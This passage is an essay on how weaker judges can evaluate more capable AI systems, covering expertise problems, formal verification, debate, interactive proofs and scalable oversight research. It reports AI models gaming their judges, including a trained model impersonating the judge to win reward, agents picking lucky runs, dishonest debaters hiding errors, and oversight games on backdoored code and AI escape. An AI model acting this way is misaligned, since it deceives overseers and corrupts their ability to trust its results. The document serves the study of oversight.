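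Questions that we cannot frame leave no such evidence. Before Georg Cantor's work in the 1870s, hardly anyone could have asked how many sizes of infinity there are, and mathematicians did not notice that the question was missing. We can identify temporary blind spots like this only after people have overcome them. We might detect a permanent one indirectly, if another being kept doing things that we could verify but not explain, and we could not even work out what problem it was solving. We would then have reason to suspect a limit without knowing what lay beyond it.

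More recently, McGinn argues in *Limits of Intelligence* that intelligence must have an upper limit because there is only so much reality to understand, and speculates that humans are about nine tenths of the way there. He compares reality to checkers, where he thinks there is little left to learn once you know the rules, and doubts that even vastly superior aliens would be much better than us at chess. But computers already beat the best human chess players easily, so there is evidently a lot of room to improve after learning the rules. To estimate what fraction of reality we have understood, McGinn would also need to know how much there is, including any part that we cannot ask about.

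## Judging a system more capable than its judges

The invented laboratory's staff would score below 94 per cent on their own test, so they have to judge a system that is better at it than they are. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises the same difficulty about medicine when he asks whether someone without medical knowledge can tell a doctor from an impostor.

Critias argues to Socrates that a general "knowledge of knowledge" would let people recognise what they and others know. Socrates replies that testing a doctor means judging whether the doctor's statements about health are true and the treatments correct, which takes knowledge of medicine. Critias's general knowledge would show at most that the doctor knew something, but not what. Socrates concludes that only another doctor can recognise a doctor.

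Patients seem to have an easier test, since they can see whether they get better. Many people recover without treatment, so one recovery proves little, but anyone who can count could compare the results of several doctors over many similar cases. That might show which doctor is the best of them, but not whether a better doctor is possible.

### What a novice can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He describes five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

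1. The experts' arguments. A novice often can't check the premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them.
2. The number of other experts on each side.
3. Assessments by people who judge experts, including degrees and professional licences.
4. Signs that an expert has something to gain from one answer.
5. Each expert's track record.

The number of supporters matters only if they think for themselves. If a guru's disciples would repeat whatever the guru said, the agreement of a hundred disciples adds no evidence that the guru is right. Similarly, if a hundred copies of the fifth system agreed that it had reached a limit, their agreement would count as little more than one opinion.

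Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. A novice cannot calculate the date of a solar eclipse but can check an expert's prediction by looking at the sky on that day. The fifth system's claim would be shown false if someone built a better system, but there is no day on which people could see that it was true.

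*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts instead will reliably give them a better justified opinion.

The problem is worst in fields where it takes an expert to evaluate an expert, which Nguyen calls cognitive islands in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. A field is an island if outsiders have no test of expertise in it and it has no link to another field where they do. Metallurgy is not an island, because outsiders can see whether bridges stay up even if few of them can follow the metallurgy. Nguyen suggests that morality and art are likely islands.

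On an island, people with slightly poor judgement may choose a poor teacher, who makes their judgement worse, so they choose an even worse teacher next. Nguyen thinks finding a real expert there may be possible, but that people have few resources for doing it. Some of what we would want from a more intelligent system, such as good moral advice, may be on an island, but its mathematics and programming are mostly not.

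### Marking answers that are better than one's own

In *Q&A*, an undated SmartPlanet interview, the psychologist David Dunning describes an experiment on how well people recognise superior reasoning. His team tested participants' logical reasoning, then showed them other students' answers to 20 questions and asked how many were right. The participants could easily spot a student who had got only about 4 right, but on average they thought a student with a perfect score had got 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates didn't help, which suggests that they lacked knowledge rather than effort.

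Dunning's explanation is that people take a correct answer for a mistake when it differs from their own. The table applies this to an invented judge who answers 12 of the 20 questions correctly and marks every candidate against the judge's own answers. Only the copy makes any of the same mistakes as the judge.

| Candidate | Correct answers | Mark from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A student who gets 4 of the judge's 12 right and nothing else | 4 | 4 |
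| A student who gets only the judge's 12 right | 12 | 12 |
| A system that gets the judge's 12 right and 6 others | 18 | 12 |
| A perfect system | 20 | 12 |
| A copy of the judge | 12 | 20 |

The judge gives full marks to a copy of itself, and it can't tell the perfect system from the one that makes two mistakes, or either of them from a student no better than itself.

There is less evidence for this than its fame suggests. Dunning and Jeremy Cone wrote up the research in a manuscript that later papers cite as unpublished. Dunning's review chapter *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015) repeats the conclusion that most people fail to recognise genius in others.

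Researchers also dispute the wider Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at a task tend to overrate themselves most. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) attributes it to the limits of the scale, because someone with the lowest possible score can err only by guessing too high, and someone with the highest only by guessing too low. Bad luck creates a similar pattern, because an unlucky score makes a person look both less skilled and more overconfident. *Skill and self-knowledge* reduced this problem by measuring skill in a separate set of trials. The pattern remained, but differences in people's ability to monitor their own thinking explained almost none of it.

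The limits of the scale must also affect Dunning's experiment on other people's answers, since nobody could guess more than 20. But random errors of two or three marks would lower the average guess for a perfect score only to about 19. Guessing close to the average for everyone would lower it further, but guessers would then also have greatly overestimated the score of the student with 4 right. So neither explanation easily fits the results as Dunning describes them, though a published replication would be stronger evidence than this argument.

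### Contests

A judge who can't assess any of the moves in a game can still count the wins. Elo ratings are calculated from game results, but only the differences between ratings are used to predict who will win. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so no point on the scale marks perfect play. If two programs each win 50 games against the other, both may be perfect or both may be far from it.

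A system can far outplay every known opponent and still make serious mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to defeat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. These opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, yet they played Go badly, and an earlier version of the paper reported that human amateurs beat them easily. Because KataGo beats amateurs, no single rating for each player could predict the winner in all three pairings.

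Training KataGo against the attack did not fix the vulnerability. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences, including a different type of neural network, and attackers still beat them all. The remaining suspected cause is self-play. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may never come across the positions it misjudges.

KataGo's ratings before 2022 showed no sign of the weakness. Even a long run of wins proves only that a player is better than the opponents it met, though a contest can show that the player is not perfect, sometimes in a single game.

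### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone who tries to factor 8,051 by testing the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. If a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, no publicly known method could generally find them with existing computers, but a laptop can check the multiplication in a fraction of a second.

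Most computer scientists believe that finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking it, but nobody has proved this. The question is known as the P versus NP problem.

If a system factored a number that no person can factor, a school pupil could confirm the answer by multiplying the factors in a calculator program.

The answers to most open problems in mathematics are harder to check than a pair of factors. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss two benchmarks whose problems require objects, such as graphs or algorithms, that are hard to find but easy for a computer to check. If a system finds the required object, the checker can confirm it, but if no such object exists, no answer will ever pass. The organisers of one benchmark estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems have no solution of the required kind.

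Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq let a computer check a proof of a general statement. A proof that passes the check is valid even if it is too long or too strange for anyone to understand.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 = 0, and the harmless-looking statement "for every natural number n, n − 1 is less than n" is false when n is 0. Because of a slip like this, a system might disprove the formal version of a famous conjecture without showing anything about the real problem.

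Adamczewski and Bloom guard against cheating with a program called Comparator, which rejects any submission that alters the statement, redefines a term in it or adds an axiom. Comparator cannot check whether the original statement captured the question a mathematician asked. They took 50 of their 68 statements from an existing library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each one against the original problem.

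### Open problems that AI has solved

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five AI models did on the 68 problems of FrontierMath Erdős. Each model got one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, disproving one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. The other four models solved none of the problems.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Every successful attempt at those three cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped it. Anyone who judged Astra by the official run would have missed three of the five problems it could solve.

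All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. These failures aren't conclusive, because most of those problems got between two and five attempts, and Astra solved two of its five in only one attempt out of three. If its chance of success on another problem is also one in three, it would fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

Requiring a Lean proof can also make a system look weaker than it is. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a difficult result that the original could cite. A system might find a correct proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

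In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed, unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, from the end of November 2026, reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Checking the rest depends on human readers.

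Readers have had trouble judging OpenAI's mathematics papers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 more. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

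In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is close to Socrates' problem, because a reader who can't follow a proof can't tell whether it is beyond them or badly written. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results and got the reply that the paper was "a serious hallucination". Unless a weaker model can identify a step that fails, its verdict is not much better evidence than the colleague's.

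The best independent support for the release comes from FrontierMath Erdős, because Bloom had chosen those problems before OpenAI published. The OpenAI manuscripts contain solutions to many of the 17 problems that Epoch AI listed as solved by 29 October, and Epoch AI links to Lean proofs that anyone can run. International Business Times reported in October that mathematicians had not confirmed the most famous claims, which were a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an advance towards the Riemann hypothesis.

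A system's correct answer may already have been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The search was useful, but it was not evidence of mathematical ability beyond that of people.

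Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would number in the thousands. These would be more useful than the successes for finding the model's limits, although the model may have spent only a few hours on each.

### Contradictions

A judge can sometimes find mistakes without knowing any of the right answers. In chess, if someone swaps the colours of all the pieces, turns the board round and gives the move to the other side, the player to move has exactly the same chances as before. Suppose a program gives this player a 70 per cent chance of winning in the first position and 40 per cent in the second. The estimates differ by 30 percentage points, so at least one of them must be wrong by 15 points or more, whatever the true figure is.

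Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that a chess engine, which may well have played better than any human, gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. They also tested for consistency in forecasting and law. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would improve and then get worse, which is impossible because a record only changes when somebody beats it. An AI judge recommended bail for one defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's history.

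The legal example is slightly weaker than the others. It relies on the principle that a longer criminal record should not make bail more likely. This principle is very reasonable, but it is a view about how courts should behave, not a rule of logic. A system that knew more law than its judges might occasionally have a good reason to break such a principle.

Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. A chess program that gave every position a 50 per cent chance of winning would never contradict itself when the colours were swapped, but it would be useless. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) varied the wording of questions to language models without changing the meaning, and found that most of the models' errors were among the answers they gave consistently.

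Consistent answers can be more reliable than inconsistent ones even when most of a model's errors are consistent. Suppose a model gives 90 consistent answers, of which 9 are wrong, and 10 inconsistent ones, of which 5 are wrong. Nine of its 14 errors are among the consistent answers, yet those answers are right 90 per cent of the time and the others only half the time. A judge could sensibly use consistency to decide what to check first, but should not skip checking because the answers are consistent.

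*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that agreed with themselves more also tended to be more vulnerable to mistakes. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that consistency causes the mistakes. The paper also cites evidence that leading models often make the same errors, so asking a second model may add little, just as disciples who repeat their guru's views add little evidence in Goldman's example.

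The laboratory's staff could use contradictions to test the claim about the ceiling itself. They might ask the fifth system for the highest score that any system of its kind could reach on the test in one hour, then ask the same about two hours in a separate conversation. Extra time cannot lower the best possible score, because a system could leave it unused. If the fifth system answers 94 per cent for one hour and 92 for two, at least one answer is wrong, but if it answers 94 both times, the staff have learned almost nothing.

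### Being persuaded

The fifth system might offer an argument instead, and the staff might find it convincing. How much their agreement should count depends on how often the system could convince them of something false.

Being convinced by a more persuasive speaker can be much weaker evidence that the speaker is right. An ordinary speaker might convince an audience 60 per cent of the time when right and 10 per cent of the time when wrong. A listener who initially gave the speaker's claim a 10 per cent chance of being true should raise that to 40 per cent once convinced. A brilliant speaker might convince the audience 90 per cent of the time when right and 80 per cent of the time when wrong, so the same listener should raise the figure only to 11 per cent.

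The staff don't know how often the fifth system could convince people of something false, and they can't assume it's rare. They could estimate this by having the system argue for false claims to colleagues who don't know the answers, although its success rate might be different for claims that nobody at the laboratory can check.

An argument counts for more when the staff can check its steps themselves, because they are then relying on the check rather than on feeling convinced. When they can't, a second system might point out the flaws, which is the idea behind debate.

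### Two systems above the judge

Experts have sometimes confirmed that an AI system did better than they had thought possible. The 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to formalise concerns the unit distance problem, which is about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a 3 by 3 grid with unit spacing, for instance, give 12 such pairs. In 1946 Erdős asked how fast the largest possible count grows as n increases.

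For decades, mathematicians believed that certain arrangements based on the square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements that beat them by a factor that keeps growing with n. External mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it, so they could be confident that the grid arrangements were not the ceiling.

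They could not tell from this that the new arrangements were the best. A theorem proved in 1984 shows that the count can't grow faster than n^(4/3), and the new arrangements fall short of that, so there may be better ones. Unlike the model's success, the theorem applies to every possible arrangement. Contests, checked answers and consistency tests are more limited because they test a system against an opponent, a problem that somebody thought of, or its own earlier answers, but never against systems that nobody has built.

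Judges may also be unable to tell apart two systems that are both far more capable than they are. If the fifth system and a rival both solve every problem that the staff can write and mark, and both fail on the problems that remain open, they will look identical to the staff, even though one might be much better at work the staff can't assess. Two of Alexander's idealised agents could be infinitely many levels apart and both correctly answer every question about ordinals that a given judge could mark.

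The staff could get further by having the two systems set problems for each other. One system might multiply two enormous primes and give the product to the other to factor, and the staff could check the answer by multiplying. Setting this puzzle is much easier than solving it, so setting one that the other system can't solve doesn't show that a system is better. Both would have to attempt puzzles of the same size. If the rival solved much larger ones than the fifth system could, the staff would know that the fifth system was not at the limit for that task. If both stopped at the same size, the staff would have another tie, like the one between the fourth and fifth systems at 94 per cent.

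## What scalable oversight can and cannot certify

Letting strong systems test each other in front of weaker judges is also a leading idea in scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones. A supervisor wants to know whether a particular answer is right, or at least acceptable, which is a different question from whether a system has reached the limit of intelligence and no better one could exist. An engineer can likewise approve a bridge after making sure it will stand, without showing that no better bridge is possible.

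### Naming something better

A judge can sometimes check that an answer is the best one by comparing it with a single alternative. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that compete to persuade a human judge in a contest only one can win. The judge asks where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska. The judge cannot tell from this answer alone whether a better destination exists, but once Bob says Bali, the judge only has to compare the two. If the judge can rank any pair of destinations correctly and Bob plays perfectly, Alice can win only by naming the best destination.

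The judge may not know all the relevant facts, so the exchange can continue. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that express service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

The invented laboratory could treat its ceiling claim in the same way. The fifth system plays Alice and claims that no program that fits on the laboratory's computer can score above 94 per cent on fresh questions within an hour. To refute this, Bob has to hand over a program that does. The staff can check it by running it, without understanding how either system works.

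This settles the claim only if Bob can hand over the rival systems and the staff can reliably compare them. The laboratory can arrange both by wording the claim narrowly. But Bob must also be able to find a better system whenever one exists. If he is a copy of the fifth system, which has already failed 300 times to improve itself, his failure to find a better system is only one more failure. To be certain of succeeding, Bob would have to be far better than the fifth system at designing systems, and the staff would need a reason to believe he was.

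### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists began studying weak checkers and powerful provers in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a checker who has little time and does not trust the prover. Suppose two unlabelled maps each show 20 towns joined by roads. The prover claims that the two networks are different, meaning that no pairing of the towns makes all the roads match. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings to rule out.

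The checker secretly picks one of the maps, moves its towns to random positions with their roads still attached, and asks which map it was. If the road networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the rearranged map could equally have come from either, so the prover has to guess and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

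Without trying any matchings, the checker becomes almost certain that none exists. Greater intelligence doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the rearranged map contains no information about the choice the prover has to guess.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in a very large class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer, however long it took, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The checker works in polynomial time, which means its number of steps is limited in the same way. For a question 100 symbols long, a limit of the length cubed would allow a million steps, whereas trying every string of 100 bits would take about 10³⁰.

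### What a debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues show that a debate between two perfect players can settle the same class of questions. The table follows their argument, where H is the judge's polynomial-time check on a question q.

| What the judge hears | Form of the claim | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) accepts | Questions that the judge can answer alone |
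| One answer, x | Some x makes H(q, x) accept | Questions with answers that are easy to check, such as factoring |
| An answer and one reply, y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y | Questions like "which destination is best?" |
| Many replies in turn | Some x₀, for every x₁, some x₂, and so on | Every question in PSPACE |

In the last row, the number of replies may grow as a fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues state as a theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

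One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes up to a million, when there are actually 78,498. Bob asks how many there are in each half of the range, and since her two figures have to add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks that half and asks again. After about 20 halvings, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge does a few additions and one test, instead of a million tests.

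Judges also don't have to read everything the debaters produce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can settle a problem efficiently, the judge needs to look at only a logarithmic number of places in the transcript. Doubling the length of the question therefore adds a roughly constant number of places.

### One line of play instead of the whole tree

A small game shows how this applies to claims about the best move. The player first chooses A, B or C. The opponent then has three possible replies, after which the player has three possible final moves, each of which gives the player a score. Each cell in the table lists the scores available after one reply.

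| First move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Score the player can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 4 | 7, 1, 3 | 6, 6, 0 | 5 |
| B | 9, 8, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 8, 0, 5 | 3 |
| C | 4, 1, 2 | 6, 5, 3 | 4, 0, 1 | 4 |

Alice claims that A guarantees 5 points and that no other move guarantees more. Bob claims that B is better. Bob then plays on from B, with Alice as his opponent. She picks reply 2, which leaves Bob a choice of 1, 3 or 2 points. He can get at most 3, so his challenge fails. If Bob doubted that A guarantees 5, they would swap roles, and Alice would play on from A and get at least 5 whatever Bob replied.

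The whole tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 positions, and the judge has inspected four of them. That fraction shrinks quickly as the game gets longer. A game with 30 possible moves at each of 40 turns can go about 10⁵⁹ ways, but the judge still sees only 41 positions.

These four positions are good evidence about the other 36 only if both sides play well. If Alice had carelessly picked reply 1, Bob would have scored 9, and the judge would have wrongly concluded that B was better. A mistake by Bob is worse for anyone assessing a ceiling. If Alice claims that C is the best move because it guarantees 4, and Bob overlooks A, the better move, he concedes and the judge accepts a false ceiling. Unlike the prover in the map example, a debater can win with a false claim if the opponent is too weak to refute it.

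Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to Go. A novice cannot tell whether a superhuman program's move is the best one, but a second copy of the program can play against it until the game ends and the novice can count the score. The weaknesses that Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in KataGo show how this can fail, because both copies may miss the same refutation.

### Why intelligence has no such tree

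Debate works in principle for bounded games because the rules list every legal move, the game must end, and anyone can work out the score at the end. There is no such list of ways to design an intelligent system, because a designer can add a new kind of memory, train on a new kind of data, or use an idea that nobody has had yet. A debate about intelligence also has no natural last move, because a system that loses today might design a successor that wins. People who disagree about which measure of intelligence matters will also disagree about who won.

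The laboratory could remove these difficulties by fixing the computer, the test and the time limit. A computer could in principle try every program that fits on the fixed computer, one after another, reusing the same memory each time. The theorem would therefore cover the claim, and Bob would need to make only one reply. But nobody can build the perfect player that the theorem assumes.

If replies can be any length, even a correct one may be useless. Suppose Alice claims that Antihydra, the six-state Turing machine from the section on proof, never stops. If it does stop, Bob can refute her by giving the number of the step at which it stops. But if that number has more digits than the judge could read in a lifetime, the judge can't check it.

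### When the honest side cannot find the argument

Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say it is an empirical question whether this holds in a particular setting. One reason for doubt is that their theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, while a real honest debater may lack the time to find the argument it needs.

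*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) puts a time limit on both the honest debater and the judge but allows the dishonest debater any strategy. For problems that have such a debate, the debater arguing for the correct answer still gets the higher expected reward.

A judge can settle a dispute over a million-step calculation by checking a single step. The honest debater runs the calculation once and reports the result. If the other debater reports a different result, the two must disagree about some step. They repeatedly compare their figures at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, which narrows the disagreement to one step in about 20 rounds, and the judge checks that step. Even if the dishonest debater has far more computing power, the judge will find the error.

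Debate helps only when the honest side has a calculation it can feasibly run. For most claims that a system has reached a ceiling, the only known calculation is to try every possible system. If the honest side had a shortcut, such as an optimality certificate, the judge could check it without a debate.

A dishonest debater can also hide an error by dividing a false claim into many parts. Suppose the fifth system sorts all possible designs into 1,000 groups and claims, for each group, that no design in it can beat 94 per cent. One of the 1,000 claims is false, but neither debater can feasibly find out which. Bob may be sure that the overall conclusion is wrong, but if he has to point to the error, he has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the right group. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

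*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task from finding the error to estimating the probability that each part is true. He might give every group 99.9 per cent, meaning he expects about one error among the 1,000. To win, Alice has to show that his estimates are off. She can't, because she can't tell the false claim from the true ones either, so hiding the error gains her nothing.

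The guarantee assumes stability, which means roughly that tiny errors in these probabilities must not change the answer. Ceiling claims seem likely to violate this assumption. If all 1,000 claims were true, Bob might still assign each a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the conclusion would depend on whether the correct figure was 99.9 or 100.

### Does debate help weaker judges?

In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and a judge program could see only the six pixels they revealed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

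Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in 2024. The debaters could read and quote from a story, while the judges had to answer questions about it without seeing it. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48 to 76 per cent, and of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate generally did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. But when no text was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than answering alone.

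Much of the benefit in Khan's experiment probably came from giving the judges facts they lacked. The laboratory's staff are in a harder position, because no debater has a text to check for whether a better system is possible.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference.

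Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, but if it holds, a critic would help the laboratory's staff only if it could recognise a false ceiling better than they could and they had a way to check its claims.

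People may benefit from debate more than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gathered 507 decisions from human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

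| Judge and method | Correct before (per cent) | Correct after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |

The improvement for people is substantial, but even after a debate, a judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time provides only weak evidence for an answer, because a coin toss would be right half the time. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

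The best format may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average, but stronger judges did about 3 or 4 per cent worse.

Most of this work is still experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

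### Students that overtake their teachers

A model can outperform the weaker model that supervises it. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. On language tasks, the resulting model often performed close to GPT-3.5's level, far above its teacher's. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

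They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

The "score with correct answers" is what the same student scores when trained on correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the student trained on correct answers 80, the student has recovered 15/20, or 75 per cent, of the gap. When a student outperforms its teacher in this way, it is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The usual explanation is that the student already has the relevant abilities, and the teacher's answers only indicate which task to apply them to. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that the effect requires earlier training on large amounts of unlabelled data.

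A plateau in these experiments turned out to be far from the limit. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. Anyone who had seen only the first result could easily have concluded that such a weak teacher could not do much better.

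The 97 per cent figure needs some caution too. The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring, and some picked out lucky runs. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. Even 100 per cent would mean only that this student had done as well as it does when trained on correct answers. A different student or training method might do better still.

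### Wider gaps

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how the chance of successful supervision depends on the gap in ability between overseer and system. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They measured the models' general ability using ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

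They then considered chains of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Each smaller step is safer, but every step has to succeed. If each of ten steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only 35 per cent of the time. The table gives their estimates for an overall gap of 400 rating points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times as often as the weaker model's.

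| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating others | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4 |

The success rates fall further as the gap widens. These models are old and the games are artificial, so the exact percentages matter less than the decline. The overseers also had an easier job than the laboratory's staff, because each game ended with a definite winner.

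In another game, two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next of these numbers, and then 21. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play this game. The programs from weak models played badly, those from better models improved steadily, and the improvement stopped once models had found this strategy. A judge who knows the strategy can fully assess the play of any system, however much more intelligent than the judge, because no system can play better than this strategy.

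### Plateaus caused by the judge

Developers often train a system by rewarding answers that a judge, usually another AI model, accepts, especially where they have no answer key. If the judge can't recognise a better answer, the system gets no extra reward for producing one, and progress may stop at a level set by the judge.

Suppose a judge accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If a system is right 70 per cent of the time, the judge will accept 78.5 per cent of its answers. If the system then learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 90 per cent of them, its overall acceptance rate rises to 93.5 per cent. Someone who saw only the acceptance rate would see what looked like rapid progress levelling off near the maximum, although the system was still right only 70 per cent of the time.

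Something similar happened when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The trained model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write in an authoritative tone and to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. Thirty per cent of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge, or an imaginary critic, in about 90 per cent of its solutions.

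In another version of the experiment, the same model also acted as a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. Accuracy then stayed near its peak for much longer. The table compares peak accuracy on problems held out from training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 |

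The judge solved only 66.7 per cent of these problems, so the model overtook it in every version. The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. This is probably the strongest result for debate training so far, though it required limiting the critic's replies to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by overwhelming the judge with long replies.

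Training with the critic levelled off before it reached 77.3 per cent, and Kenton and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why. Another of their experiments suggests that the judge was part of the reason. When they trained the critic with access to the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately but made only slow progress at convincing the judge. Whatever the cause, 74.7 per cent was not the model's ceiling, because the same model did better with correct answers.

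The most direct way to test whether a judge is responsible for a plateau is to change only the judge and keep the system, the problems and the training method the same. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports this test on very small models and school-level arithmetic problems. The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 61 per cent of new problems before this training.

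| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted late in training (per cent) | Accuracy after training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
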